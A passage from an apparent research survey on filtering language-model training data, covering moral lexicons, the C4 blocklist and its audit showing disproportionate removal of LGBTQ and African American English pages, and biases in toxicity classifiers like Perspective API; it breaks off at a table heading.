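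Trager and colleagues found a similar weakness in larger models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B reached an F1 of up to 0.836 at detecting hate speech in the study's tweets, but often scored below 0.35 at naming the moral values involved. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The scores still suggest that naming a moral foundation is harder than detecting hate speech.

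### Whether people use the words for what they value

All of these tests compare a lexicon with someone's reading of a text. Psychologists who instead want to know what the writer values usually use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how much various considerations matter to them.

Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, asked Japanese participants to describe situations that followed or violated each moral foundation, then counted the dictionary words in their answers. The dictionary assigned the descriptions to the correct foundations. Participants with higher questionnaire scores for care or fairness also used more of the dictionary's words for that foundation, but this did not hold for the other foundations, such as authority and loyalty.

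*Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, a study of Japanese Twitter users, also found a link between people's moral concerns and their language. Zangari and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that some moral concerns are easier to observe in language than others.

Comparing one foundation's score with another's is risky. If a corpus contains many care words and few sanctity words, its writers may value sanctity less, or they may express it in words that the lexicon lacks. A developer who added text until the five scores were equal could end up with too much text expressing the foundations that the lexicon detects poorly.

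### Translating the eMFD

Building a new lexicon for each language is slow, so researchers often translate an existing one. For *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of how language models reason about moral dilemmas, Farid, Lin and colleagues machine-translated the eMFD into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated each entry back into English, asked native speakers to check doubtful cases, and measured how similar the back-translations were to the original words. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity was 0.81 for Hindi, 0.78 for Russian, 0.76 for Spanish, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68 for Arabic.

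This check covers the words but not their weights. "Suffer" has a care weight of 0.32 because of how often Americans highlighted it in American news. The translation assigns the same weight to the corresponding Hindi word, although no Hindi speakers did any highlighting. The Hindi word may have other uses, or readers may associate it with a different foundation.

Farid and colleagues used the translated lexicons to score the models' explanations sentence by sentence. Moral vocabulary was consistently weaker in Hindi than in English or Chinese. Hindi had the highest similarity in the translation check, so poor translation is not an obvious explanation. But the scores can't show whether the models used less moral language in Hindi or the American weights suited Hindi less well.

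They also scored translated dilemmas with the lexicons and checked which foundations predicted that a model would call an action permissible. Care did so in four of the six languages. In a second test, they used dilemmas written in each language, and moral values measured by questionnaire from people in that community, to predict which action a model would choose. Care was not a significant predictor in any language. This test used only 194 dilemmas per language, far fewer than the first, so it could have missed a real effect. Still, the apparent importance of care in the first test may have come partly from the translated text or the lexicon.

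Matsuo and colleagues used a partly automatic method to adapt the original MFD to Japanese, producing a dictionary of 718 terms. Even with a dictionary developed for the language, *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* warns that differences between Japanese and English users may come from the connotations of particular words rather than from culture.

### One culture's categories

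Critics also object to the theory behind the lexicons. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) cites Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland, who doubted that the foundations are innate and called the choice of five "contrived". *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) lists further disputes over how many foundations there are and whether they are stable across cultures. One critical paper found that the theory's claims about political and religious differences did not replicate well among Black Americans.

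Other evidence supports a five-factor model. Zangari and colleagues describe a large questionnaire study that found the same five factors across many cultures, though people in Eastern cultures valued the five more evenly than people in Western ones. In Sweden, a very secular country, five factors fitted people's answers better than two or three, but the fit was imperfect.

Support for the five categories doesn't show which words belong in them, so people have to decide whether a word like "father" suggests authority. The eMFD links "immigrant" to authority. It used hundreds of annotators instead of a few experts, but all the annotators were American, as were most of the news outlets whose articles they annotated.

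Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, used the same annotation platform as the eMFD but built their lexicon on a different theory, that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Choosing a moral lexicon means choosing a theory of morality, and a developer who uses the lexicon's scores to filter or reward text builds that choice into the model.

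### The case for moral lexicons

Defenders of lexicons can accept that trained models are more accurate on single texts. One of their arguments is transparency, which even Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as an advantage of word lists in general. Anyone who opened the file could see the problem with "father" and "mother", while a similar bias in a neural network could go unnoticed until someone tested for it.

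Lexicons also make studies easier to compare. A fixed dictionary gives the same text the same score every year, while a commercial language model may change or disappear. Comparability can be a reason to keep an inferior dictionary. *Morality-based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* uses the original MFD rather than newer English lexicons because the MFD had a Japanese counterpart, which allowed both languages to be measured in the same way. Studies also need to use the same settings, since a program that reduces "deified" to "deify" will produce different scores from one that doesn't.

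The best argument for moral lexicons is that many uses average scores over large numbers of texts. The GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile* describes eMFD scores for more than 634 million news articles in 65 languages, and includes a caution about how simple the matching was. Running a large language model over that many articles would cost far more. If the errors are random, one wrong score hardly matters at this scale, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. An average over 10,000 texts has a hundredth of the random error of a single score.

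Simmons provides some evidence that averaging works. He prompted four language models to write moral arguments as a liberal or a conservative, and scored thousands of replies with the MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD. Moral foundations theory predicts more care and fairness from liberals and more loyalty, authority and sanctity from conservatives. Of the 60 combinations of model, dictionary and foundation, 49 showed a difference in the predicted direction, and the other 11 differences were all smaller than one percentage point. The three dictionaries share few words, so a handful of odd entries probably did not produce the pattern.

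Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. If a dictionary counts every "father" as a sign of authority, scoring a million posts about fathers will give a precise but wrong answer. Such errors do less harm in comparisons between similar texts, such as two newspapers' coverage of the same events, because they raise both scores by about the same amount. They would distort a comparison between news articles and family quarrels.

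A developer could therefore use a moral lexicon to check whether a filter had changed the mix of moral vocabulary in a corpus, provided someone also looked at which words caused the change. Using one to decide whether to keep a particular page is much harder to justify, because the result isn't averaged over many pages and may depend on a single word such as "refuse".

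## The C4 blocklist and what it removed, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 Google's C4 team filtered its training data by deleting every web page that contained a word from the Shutterstock list, a much cruder tool than a moral lexicon. In 2021 Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without that step and examined the pages it had removed.

### A list made for search suggestions

In 2011 the stock photograph company Shutterstock added autocomplete, which suggests searches as a person types, according to its post *feersum in the wild* (2011). Users had attached billions of keywords to the company's images, and Shutterstock did not want the obscene ones to appear as suggestions. It published the filter it used for autocomplete and for its recommendation engine as *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The list has 28 versions, including Kabyle,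 Esperanto and Klingon, and the English version has about 400 entries. The list's licence lets anyone copy it, and its maintainers invited people to add words.

The maintainers admitted that the choice of words was subjective. They decided whether to include a word by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They added that the answer varies with culture, language and place, so they could only make their best guess.

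That test makes sense for autocomplete. "Sex" is on the list, and a photo library has good reason not to suggest it to someone who has typed "se". Anyone who wants the word can type one more letter. The test works much less well for choosing a language model's training data, because many words that a company would not suggest to a stranger are ordinary words in medicine or law.

Search suggestions had caused complaints before. Boulton (2010), in *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete*, reported that the publication *2600* had collected words, including "amateur", "lesbian" and "bisexual", for which Google's new instant search showed no results as people typed. Google blamed an autocomplete system that it was still refining.

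Other programmers soon found uses for the Shutterstock list. A page on GitHub, where the list is hosted, lists among its users a tool that checks edits to place names on OpenStreetMap and a company that keeps offensive words out of polls and surveys. A mistake in either case affects a single place name or poll answer, and a person can correct it.

### Why Google's team used it

Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built C4 to train T5, a language model. They started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reports that most of the archive's text was gibberish or boilerplate such as menus and error messages. The team therefore cleaned it with simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They dropped pages with fewer than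 five sentences, pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. They also deleted repeated passages and kept only pages to which a language detector assigned at least a 99 percent probability of being English.

Raffel and colleagues presented the blocklist as a way to remove unhelpful text rather than as a safety measure. They grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with the tasks they wanted T5 to do, such as translating and answering questions.

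Orr (2023), in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, interviewed one of C4's creators about the choice of blocklist. The team wanted a corpus that outsiders could use, so it could not draw on Google's private crawl of the web. Google would not let it release an exclusion list of its own either. None of the project's nine engineers was responsible for the dataset or felt able to lead the work of defining harmful web content. By using a public list, they left that judgement to the people who had written it. The creator called the list "the best bad option" and the pipeline "bone-headed filtering", and said that the team had somewhat expected it to exclude marginalised people but had not intended this.

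Google's lawyers also stopped the team from releasing the finished corpus, so the team released code to rebuild it. This mattered for the audit because anyone who could afford to run the code could also rebuild the corpus with a single rule switched off.

Raffel and colleagues tested whether their cleaning helped by training the same model on C4 and on a version that had gone through only the language detector. C4 gave better results on all seven of their measures. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the score rose from 81.5 to 83.3, and on the harder SuperGLUE it rose from 68.0 to 71.4. But they switched off all the other rules together, including the blocklist, so the comparison does not show what effect the blocklist had. The gain could have come entirely from removing menus, code and repeated text.

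Another of their experiments suggests that the blocklist did little harm by reducing the amount of text. The test model trained on only about 34 billion tokens, a small part of the corpus. When the team cut C4 to about half a billion tokens and repeated them 64 times, the GLUE score fell by only 0.4 points and the SuperGLUE score rose slightly.

The kind of text made more difference. Training the model on Wikipedia and e-books instead of C4 nearly doubled its exact-match score on MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction, from 25.8 to 50.9. Since the one-match rule removes nearly every novel-length text, the blocklist may have weakened T5's reading comprehension somewhat, but nobody on the project measured this effect.

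### How much the blocklist removed

Running Google's code to build C4 cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran it and published three versions of the corpus. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, one version was made the same way as C4 but without the blocklist, so any difference between those two is an effect of the list.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
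|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4, with the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 30 million pages and 42 billion tokens, only about 3 percent of all the text removed in cleaning. The other rules had already deleted most of the crawl, no doubt including many pages that the list would have caught. The text the list removed had passed every other test for natural English.

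The one-match rule favours short pages, so it could account for some of the gap in length between the removed pages (about 1,400 tokens on average) and those that stayed (about 430). One can work out how much. When the chance p that any word is listed is small, a page of n words is removed with a chance of about n × p, so a page of 1,000 words is twice as likely to go as a page of 500. Weighting pages by their length in this way gives

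average length of removed pages = m × (1 + c²)

where m is the average length of all the pages and c is the standard deviation of their lengths divided by m. Before the blocklist, m was about 500 tokens. For removed pages to average 1,400, c must be about 1.3, which means a standard deviation of roughly 670 tokens. Very long pages need a somewhat larger spread, because their chance of removal cannot rise above 1.

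Page lengths on the web vary enormously, so a spread of that size is believable. Random matches, at a rate of about 1.5 listed words per 10,000, could have produced the whole gap. The matches were not random, since some kinds of page use these words far more than others, but the length of the removed pages is not enough to show that they were a different kind of writing.

### What the removed pages were about

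Thirty million pages are too many to read, so Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 and had a program sort them by vocabulary. They first turned each page into a list of numbers, one for each word, by a method called TF-IDF:

weight of a word = times it occurs on the page × log(number of pages ÷ number of pages containing it)

This is the usual form of the formula. A word such as "the" gets a weight near zero because it is on almost every page, while "chemotherapy" gets a high weight on the few pages that use it. The team compressed these lists and sorted them into 50 groups with k-means. This algorithm places a centre for each group among the pages, assigns each page to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the middle of its pages. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

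Sixteen of the 50 groups were largely sexual, and these contained 31 percent of the sampled pages. Other groups contained pages about science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. If the sample is representative, the blocklist removed about 9 million pages from the sexual groups and 21 million from the rest.

The word "sex" could account for many of the harmless pages removed. It appears in medical papers that report patients' sex and in statutes that ban sex discrimination. If the program treats a hyphen as the edge of a word, it also matches "sex" in "same-sex marriage". Dodge and colleagues found legislative debates about same-sex marriage among the removed pages.

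The 31 percent figure does not measure the list's precision. Some of the other groups consisted of hate speech, which the filter was also supposed to remove, and a mainly medical group can contain some pornography. There are also errors in the other direction, because TF-IDF counts words without regard to context, as the blocklist does, and would probably put a frank page of contraception advice in a sexual group. Dodge and colleagues caution that even people would not fully agree on which pages were inappropriate. The clusters do show that much of what the list removed was about ordinary subjects, and that those subjects would have been hard to guess from the list.

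### Pages that mention social groups

The next question for the auditors was whether some groups of people lost more pages than others. They wrote 22 search patterns for words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, such as `lesbians?`, in which the question mark makes the "s" optional. For each pattern they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal. PMI compares how often two things happen together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

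PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) ÷ (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

Dividing through by P(mention) gives a form that is easier to read:

PMI = log [ P(removal, given the mention) ÷ P(removal) ]

The blocklist removed 7.6 percent of all pages. If it also removed 7.6 percent of the pages that mention Christians, the PMI for that pattern would be 0. With base-2 logarithms, each additional point doubles the removal rate, so a PMI of 1 would mean the blocklist removed about 15 percent of those pages, and a PMI of 2 about 30 percent.

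The patterns for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "heterosexual" and "bisexual") had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. That group includes "heterosexual", which suggests that the list tended to remove pages about sexuality in general. People seldom write "heterosexual" unless they are discussing sexuality, and pages that do so are likely to contain "sex" as well.

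Long pages are more likely to contain both identity words and listed words, which raises the PMI of nearly every pattern. The order of the patterns is therefore more informative than their values. But the order is also flawed, because some patterns match words with other meanings. The patterns for "black" and "white" also match pages about black shoes and white paint. Such pages are no more likely than average to contain obscenities, so they pull the PMI of the racial patterns towards zero. Dodge and colleagues avoided "Black" as a search term in another part of their study for this reason. The list may have affected pages about race more than the ranking suggests.

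The team read a random sample of 50 removed pages and reported that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 50 for each word, in which case they would be 11 and 18 pages. Several of these pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating.

With samples of only 50 pages per word, the true share of harmless pages could be anywhere from about 13 to 35 percent for "lesbian" and from about 24 to 50 percent for "gay". In a corpus of this size, even the low ends of these ranges would mean that the blocklist removed a lot of harmless writing.

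The same figures mean that 78 percent of the removed "lesbian" pages and 64 percent of the "gay" ones were sexual or offensive. Both are far above the 31 percent of all removed pages that fell into sexual groups, most likely because pornographic sites use "lesbian" and "gay" as category labels. Much of the high PMI for these words therefore comes from pornography that the filter was meant to remove. The audit does not give the share of all harmless pages mentioning "gay" that the blocklist deleted, which is the number that would matter most to people who write about gay life. Calculating it would require a similar reading of the pages that stayed.

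### African American English

The most often quoted finding concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues thought it neither feasible nor ethical to guess the race of each page's author, so they estimated which variety of English the page used. They used a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which gives the probability that a text is in African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a fourth category. They assigned each page to the most probable category. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the published rates and shares.

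| Variety | Share removed | Share of C4 | Pages before blocklist | Pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% | 440,000 | 185,000 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% | 480,000 | 155,000 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% | 381 million | 24 million |
| Other | 7.2% | 2.0% | 8 million | 600,000 |

The blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in African American English, almost seven times the rate for pages in White-aligned English (6.2 percent). The published figures are slightly inconsistent. White-aligned pages make up nearly the whole corpus, so the total loss should be a little over 6 percent, but the blocklist removed 7.6 percent of all pages. The researchers may have left some pages out of the dialect analysis. The discrepancy is much too small to explain the difference between the two dialects.

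The reliability of that difference depends on the dialect model. Blodgett and colleagues started with 59.2 million tweets sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. They used census data to find the racial make-up of each tweet's neighbourhood, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged it over each user's tweets. They then trained a model to learn four vocabularies, one for each census category (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). They assumed that a user's mixture of vocabularies would roughly follow the make-up of the places they tweeted from, but the words in each tweet could shift the estimate. The model could therefore assign a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood to a different category.

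The model's African-American vocabulary reflected real features of AAE. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to the dialect's pronunciation, such as "sumn" for "something". Thirty were at least as likely in that vocabulary as in the model's others, and 13 were at least a hundred times as likely. Phrases with AAE grammar, such as "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habit, were about 12 times as common among users whom the model linked strongly to that vocabulary as among those it linked to the white one.

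These checks all used tweets. Blodgett and colleagues had excluded tweets with links and users with 1,000 or more followers in order to keep only casual conversation. Web pages are longer and often edited. The model will classify a Black journalist's article as White-aligned if it is in standard English. Blodgett and colleagues also stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. The 42 percent is therefore an estimate for pages that resemble Black Twitter users' casual writing, and does not measure how much of all Black authors' writing the list removed.

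A harder problem is that the model and the blocklist may depend on the same words. The model classifies a text by its vocabulary, and Blodgett and colleagues found respelled swear words among those most typical of the African-American category. If ordinary swear words affect the classification in a similar way, a page full of them is more likely both to be classified as AAE and to be removed, whoever wrote it. Some of the 185,000 pages might then be pornography or song lyrics that the model misclassified.

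But the overlap may be how the filter harms AAE speakers. The Shutterstock list includes the form of a racial slur that some AAE speakers use for a friend, so their pages would match more often because of how they talk. Masking the listed words before estimating the dialect, or reading a few hundred of the removed pages, could separate the two explanations. The audit's hand check covered only pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay".

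The figure for Hispanic-aligned English is less reliable because Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what their Hispanic and Asian categories represented. Spanish words were mostly in the Asian category, along with other foreign languages, and the team excluded both categories from its dialect comparisons. Dodge and colleagues treated the Asian category as "other" but reported the Hispanic one under its own name.

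The blocklist also explains only a small part of why C4 contains so little AAE. AAE made up just 0.11 percent of pages before the list was applied and 0.07 percent afterwards. Much AAE writing may never have been in the crawl. The rule that every line must end in a punctuation mark would remove a lot of informal writing. The language detector may have removed more, since Blodgett and colleagues found that such tools recognised English less reliably in AAE tweets than in white-aligned ones. All three published versions of the corpus had gone through a language detector, so comparing them cannot reveal that loss.

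### Prejudice that the list left in

Another experiment by Dodge and colleagues suggests that C4 still contained prejudice after the filtering. They asked UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, 294,000 questions. A typical question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver, although the text gave no basis for an answer. The model linked "Jewish" with the favourable answer 67 percent of the time and "Arab" 37 percent of the time.

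They then looked for a possible source of this bias in C4, using a lexicon of positive and negative words. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2 percent of the words found in the lexicon were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap was 7.5 percentage points with this lexicon, which the team trusted most, 2.0 with VADER, and 1.4 with a short list they wrote themselves. It also varied by website, from 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles to almost nothing in those from Al Jazeera. The team said they had not shown that the text caused the model's bias. None of this text contained a word from the Shutterstock list, and a list of obscenities could not have removed it, because people can express hostility or contempt for a group in polite words.

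The filter may also have missed some words it was meant to catch. Orr notes that the *Washington Post* found "swastika" more than 72,000 times in C4, although the word is on the list and the one-match rule should have kept it out entirely. The newspaper may have searched a copy built without the blocklist or with another version of it.

### The argument about LGBTQ communities

Critics had predicted some of the audit's results. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential critique of large language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) found that the Shutterstock list consisted overwhelmingly of words about sex, with a handful of racial slurs and terms linked to white supremacy. They accepted that it might remove pornography and certain kinds of hate speech. But they argued that because it also contained "twink", a gay slang word for a slim young man, filtering with it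 would weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. They credited this observation to William Agnew, who also worked on the C4 audit.

They argue that the blocklist is the last of several steps at which some groups' writing is lost. People do not have equal access to the internet. Those who face harassment on the big platforms may leave for smaller forums, which a crawler is less likely to find because fewer sites link to them. A filter that then deletes pages containing a community's own slang removes text in which people reclaim a slur or describe themselves with affection. What remains about the group comes disproportionately from outsiders. An essay in Startwords adds that the filter also deletes discussions of the listed words, including direct criticism of them.

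The hand check supports part of this. The list removed harmless pages about gay and lesbian life, and it removed pages about sexual orientation at a higher rate than pages about race. It is harder to say whether the list left the corpus with a worse picture of LGBTQ people, because it also removed pornography that used the same words. Suppose 1,000 pages mention "lesbian", of which 400 are sexual or offensive and 600 are harmless. If the blocklist removes 250 pages, and 22 percent of those are harmless, as in the audit, it removes 195 sexual or offensive pages and 55 harmless ones. The corpus loses 9 percent of the harmless pages, but the harmless share rises from 60 to 73 percent, or 545 of the remaining 750 pages.

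Only the 22 percent in this example comes from the audit, and with other starting numbers the harmless share could fall. The example shows that a filter can delete a community's own writing and still make a model less likely to associate that community with pornography. Bender and colleagues would reply that writing by a community and writing about it are not interchangeable. If most of the 55 pages came from forums where lesbians talk to each other, and most of the 545 were news reports, a model would learn how journalists write about lesbians and much less about how lesbians write. Neither the critique nor the audit measured this.

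### What the model lost

Dodge and colleagues classify the blocklist's harm as allocational, meaning that a group gets an unequal share of some benefit. They argue that a model trained with less text by and about a group will perform worse for its members, who then get less from services such as translation and search. They distinguish this from representational harm, which is an unfair picture of a group, such as the link between "Arab" and bad driving.

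This is a reasonable expectation, but the audit did not test it. A test would have required training a model on each version of the corpus and comparing how well the two handled AAE and text about LGBTQ people. The effect on AAE might be small, because the corpus had so little of it in either version. But when a model has few examples of a dialect, losing two-fifths of them could matter more than losing the same share of a plentiful one.

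The blocklist affected T5's vocabulary in a way that is easy to verify. A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and T5's developers used a program to choose that vocabulary from the cleaned text, which contained none of the listed words. T5 therefore has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex". It can still process the word, and later training data may include it, but T5 starts that training without having learned what the two pieces mean together.

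Models other than T5 were also trained on C4. According to Orr, it made up 12.5 percent of the training text for LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and other developers applied the Shutterstock list to their own corpora.

### Whether to use a blocklist at all

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter corpora built from the web. They gave two reasons besides the unequal losses: hateful and lewd writing often contains no listed word, and how offensive a word is depends on who uses it and where. They cited research in which people found a reclaimed slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one.

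There is also a good case for the blocklist. It removed about 9 million largely sexual pages in a single pass, at almost no cost, for a small team that had no time to curate the web by hand. Without it, those pages would have gone into training along with the hate speech that the list caught. The audit counted harmless pages that the filter removed but did not examine what a model would have learned if the pornography had stayed. For a model that children might use, losing some legal and medical pages could be acceptable, especially as C4 had far more text than T5's baseline training needed. Losing whole dialects and communities is harder to accept, because little other AAE text survives, whereas plenty of other text about law does.

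The list also made the audit possible, because it was public and anyone with the code could switch off the single step that applied it. Bender and colleagues' discussion of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, provides an unintended contrast. OpenAI filtered its web text with a classifier that favoured pages similar to those Reddit users linked to, and nobody outside the company knew what else it had removed. C4's blocklist has a worse reputation than OpenAI's filter partly because outsiders could check what the blocklist removed.

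The filter could also have been modified. Much of the damage came from removing pages after a single match and from listing a few ordinary words such as "sex". Taking those words off the list would have kept many medical and legal pages, and requiring several matches would have kept long pages that used a listed word once. Neither change would have helped an AAE speaker who often uses a listed word. Bender and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy in which a corpus is built by choosing what to put in, with deliberate effort to include under-represented communities. That takes people and money, and the creator Orr interviewed said the C4 team lacked the time and resources for manual curation.

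The remaining alternative was to filter pages with a trained classifier. Dodge and colleagues did not compare the blocklist with one, and the classifiers of the time had a similar fault. Bender and colleagues noted that Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned a marginalised group.

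## Learned toxicity classifiers and their own errors, 2017 to 2026

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so nobody has to decide in advance which words are bad. When Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists in 2021, classifiers were the obvious replacement. The best-known example was Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened in 2017. A website sent it a comment and got back a toxicity score. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

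Stranisci and Hardmeier name Google's Gemini and DeepMind's Gopher among the language models whose developers also used Perspective during training. The builders of Dolma, an open corpus, used a smaller classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### How a comment gets its score

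An early version of Jigsaw's model learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters marked whether each comment was toxic, which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) later introduced a large set of online comments in which crowd workers had also marked references to identity.

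During training, the model gives each comment a score p between 0 and 1. The training program compares the score with the label y, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. The usual measure of error is

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Some developers set y to the share of raters who called the comment toxic. The loss on a comment is then lowest when p equals that share, so a comment that three in ten raters found toxic should score 0.3. A classifier trained this way estimates what share of people would object to a comment rather than how bad it is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

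Whoever uses the score has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Perspective's documentation suggested anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) note in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. The right choice is hard to work out from the score alone. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic. On the open web, toxic pages are far rarer. If a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance in the balanced set, and 3 percent of the pages in a crawl are toxic, then

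odds = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.03 ÷ 0.97) = 0.07

which is a chance of about 7 percent. Even a score of 0.9 would mean only about 22 percent. This assumes that toxic and harmless pages score much as toxic and harmless comments did, which is generous, since Jigsaw built the tool for short comments.

Hartmann and colleagues also list details that users could easily miss. Jigsaw's public definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a developer who sent it a whole web page would have received a score for just the opening paragraph, whereas a blocklist checks every word.

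### How a classifier relearns a word list

The first versions of Jigsaw's model gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the training comments. They picked 51 identity terms and counted how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

From those counts one can estimate how many of the comments containing a word were toxic:

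P(toxic, given the word) = P(word, given toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P(word)

About 9.6 percent of the comments in their test set were toxic. Using that as P(toxic) gives the last column of the table.

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Comments with the word that were toxic (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
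| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The estimates for rare words are rough, because only about 40 comments contained "heterosexual", but the pattern explains the error. For example, a simple classifier might add up a weight for each word, starting from a 9.6 percent chance that a comment is toxic. "Gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so its weight multiplies the odds by 13 and raises the chance to 58 percent. "I", "am", "a" and "man" appear in all sorts of comments and change little. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags "I am a gay man". Training has given it an entry for "gay" much like one in a handwritten blocklist.

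Jigsaw's model was a convolutional neural network, which can pick up patterns across neighbouring words, so it could have learned that "gay man" is usually harmless. But by the same estimates, only about 270 harmless comments in the training data contained "gay", compared with about 370 toxic ones. Dixon and colleagues concluded that with so few counterexamples, training did not require the model to make the distinction.

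### Adding harmless examples

To supply the missing examples, they took 4,620 texts containing the most affected identity terms from Wikipedia articles and assumed that all were harmless. They checked 1,000 of these by hand, and 99.5 percent were. They added enough texts to bring the proportion of toxic comments among comments containing each term down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length.

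To test the repaired model, they put identity terms into sentence templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", to produce 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. They compared the model with the original and with a control whose training data had 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia texts added. They trained each version ten times because results vary between runs.

The repair made false positive rates more even across the terms, though some terms still had much higher rates than others. The sum of the gaps between each term's rate and the overall rate shrank by 29 percent, whereas in the control it grew slightly. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

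The fix takes little work. A plain blocklist has no equivalent, because the only way to stop it from matching harmless uses of "gay" is to delete the entry, which lets abusive uses through too. But the fix depends on someone knowing which words need correcting. Dixon and colleagues used a list of 51 hand-picked terms to correct the word associations their classifier had learned, and said they hoped to remove the need to choose terms by hand. The fix also doesn't help people whose comments a classifier misjudges because of how they speak.

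### African American English and the people who label it

In African American English, "his ass" can mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Perspective classifier gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent.

They looked for the cause in two widely used sets of labelled tweets, the Davidson dataset and a larger one of about 100,000 tweets. In both, tweets that the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues rated as more likely to be AAE were more often labelled "offensive" or "abusive". Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the Davidson data wrongly labelled 46.3 percent of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in White-aligned English. For the one trained on the larger dataset,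 the rates of wrongly labelling tweets as abusive were 26.0 and 4.5 percent.

A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3 percent of AAE tweets and 87.5 percent of White-aligned ones, probably because so many AAE tweets were labeled "offensive" that predicting that label was usually correct.

Because the dialect model may partly be detecting swear words, Sap and colleagues also used tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race. On average, their Davidson-trained classifier gave tweets by Black participants a 20.0 percent chance of being offensive, compared with 13.5 percent for tweets by white participants. This gap is smaller than the one by dialect, as expected, because not all of the Black participants' tweets were in AAE. Both comparisons prove bias only if one assumes, as the team openly did, that tweets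 are on average equally toxic across dialects.

Their most useful experiment tested the labellers. They showed 1,351 tweets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected five judgements per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. They told the third group to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

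| What workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
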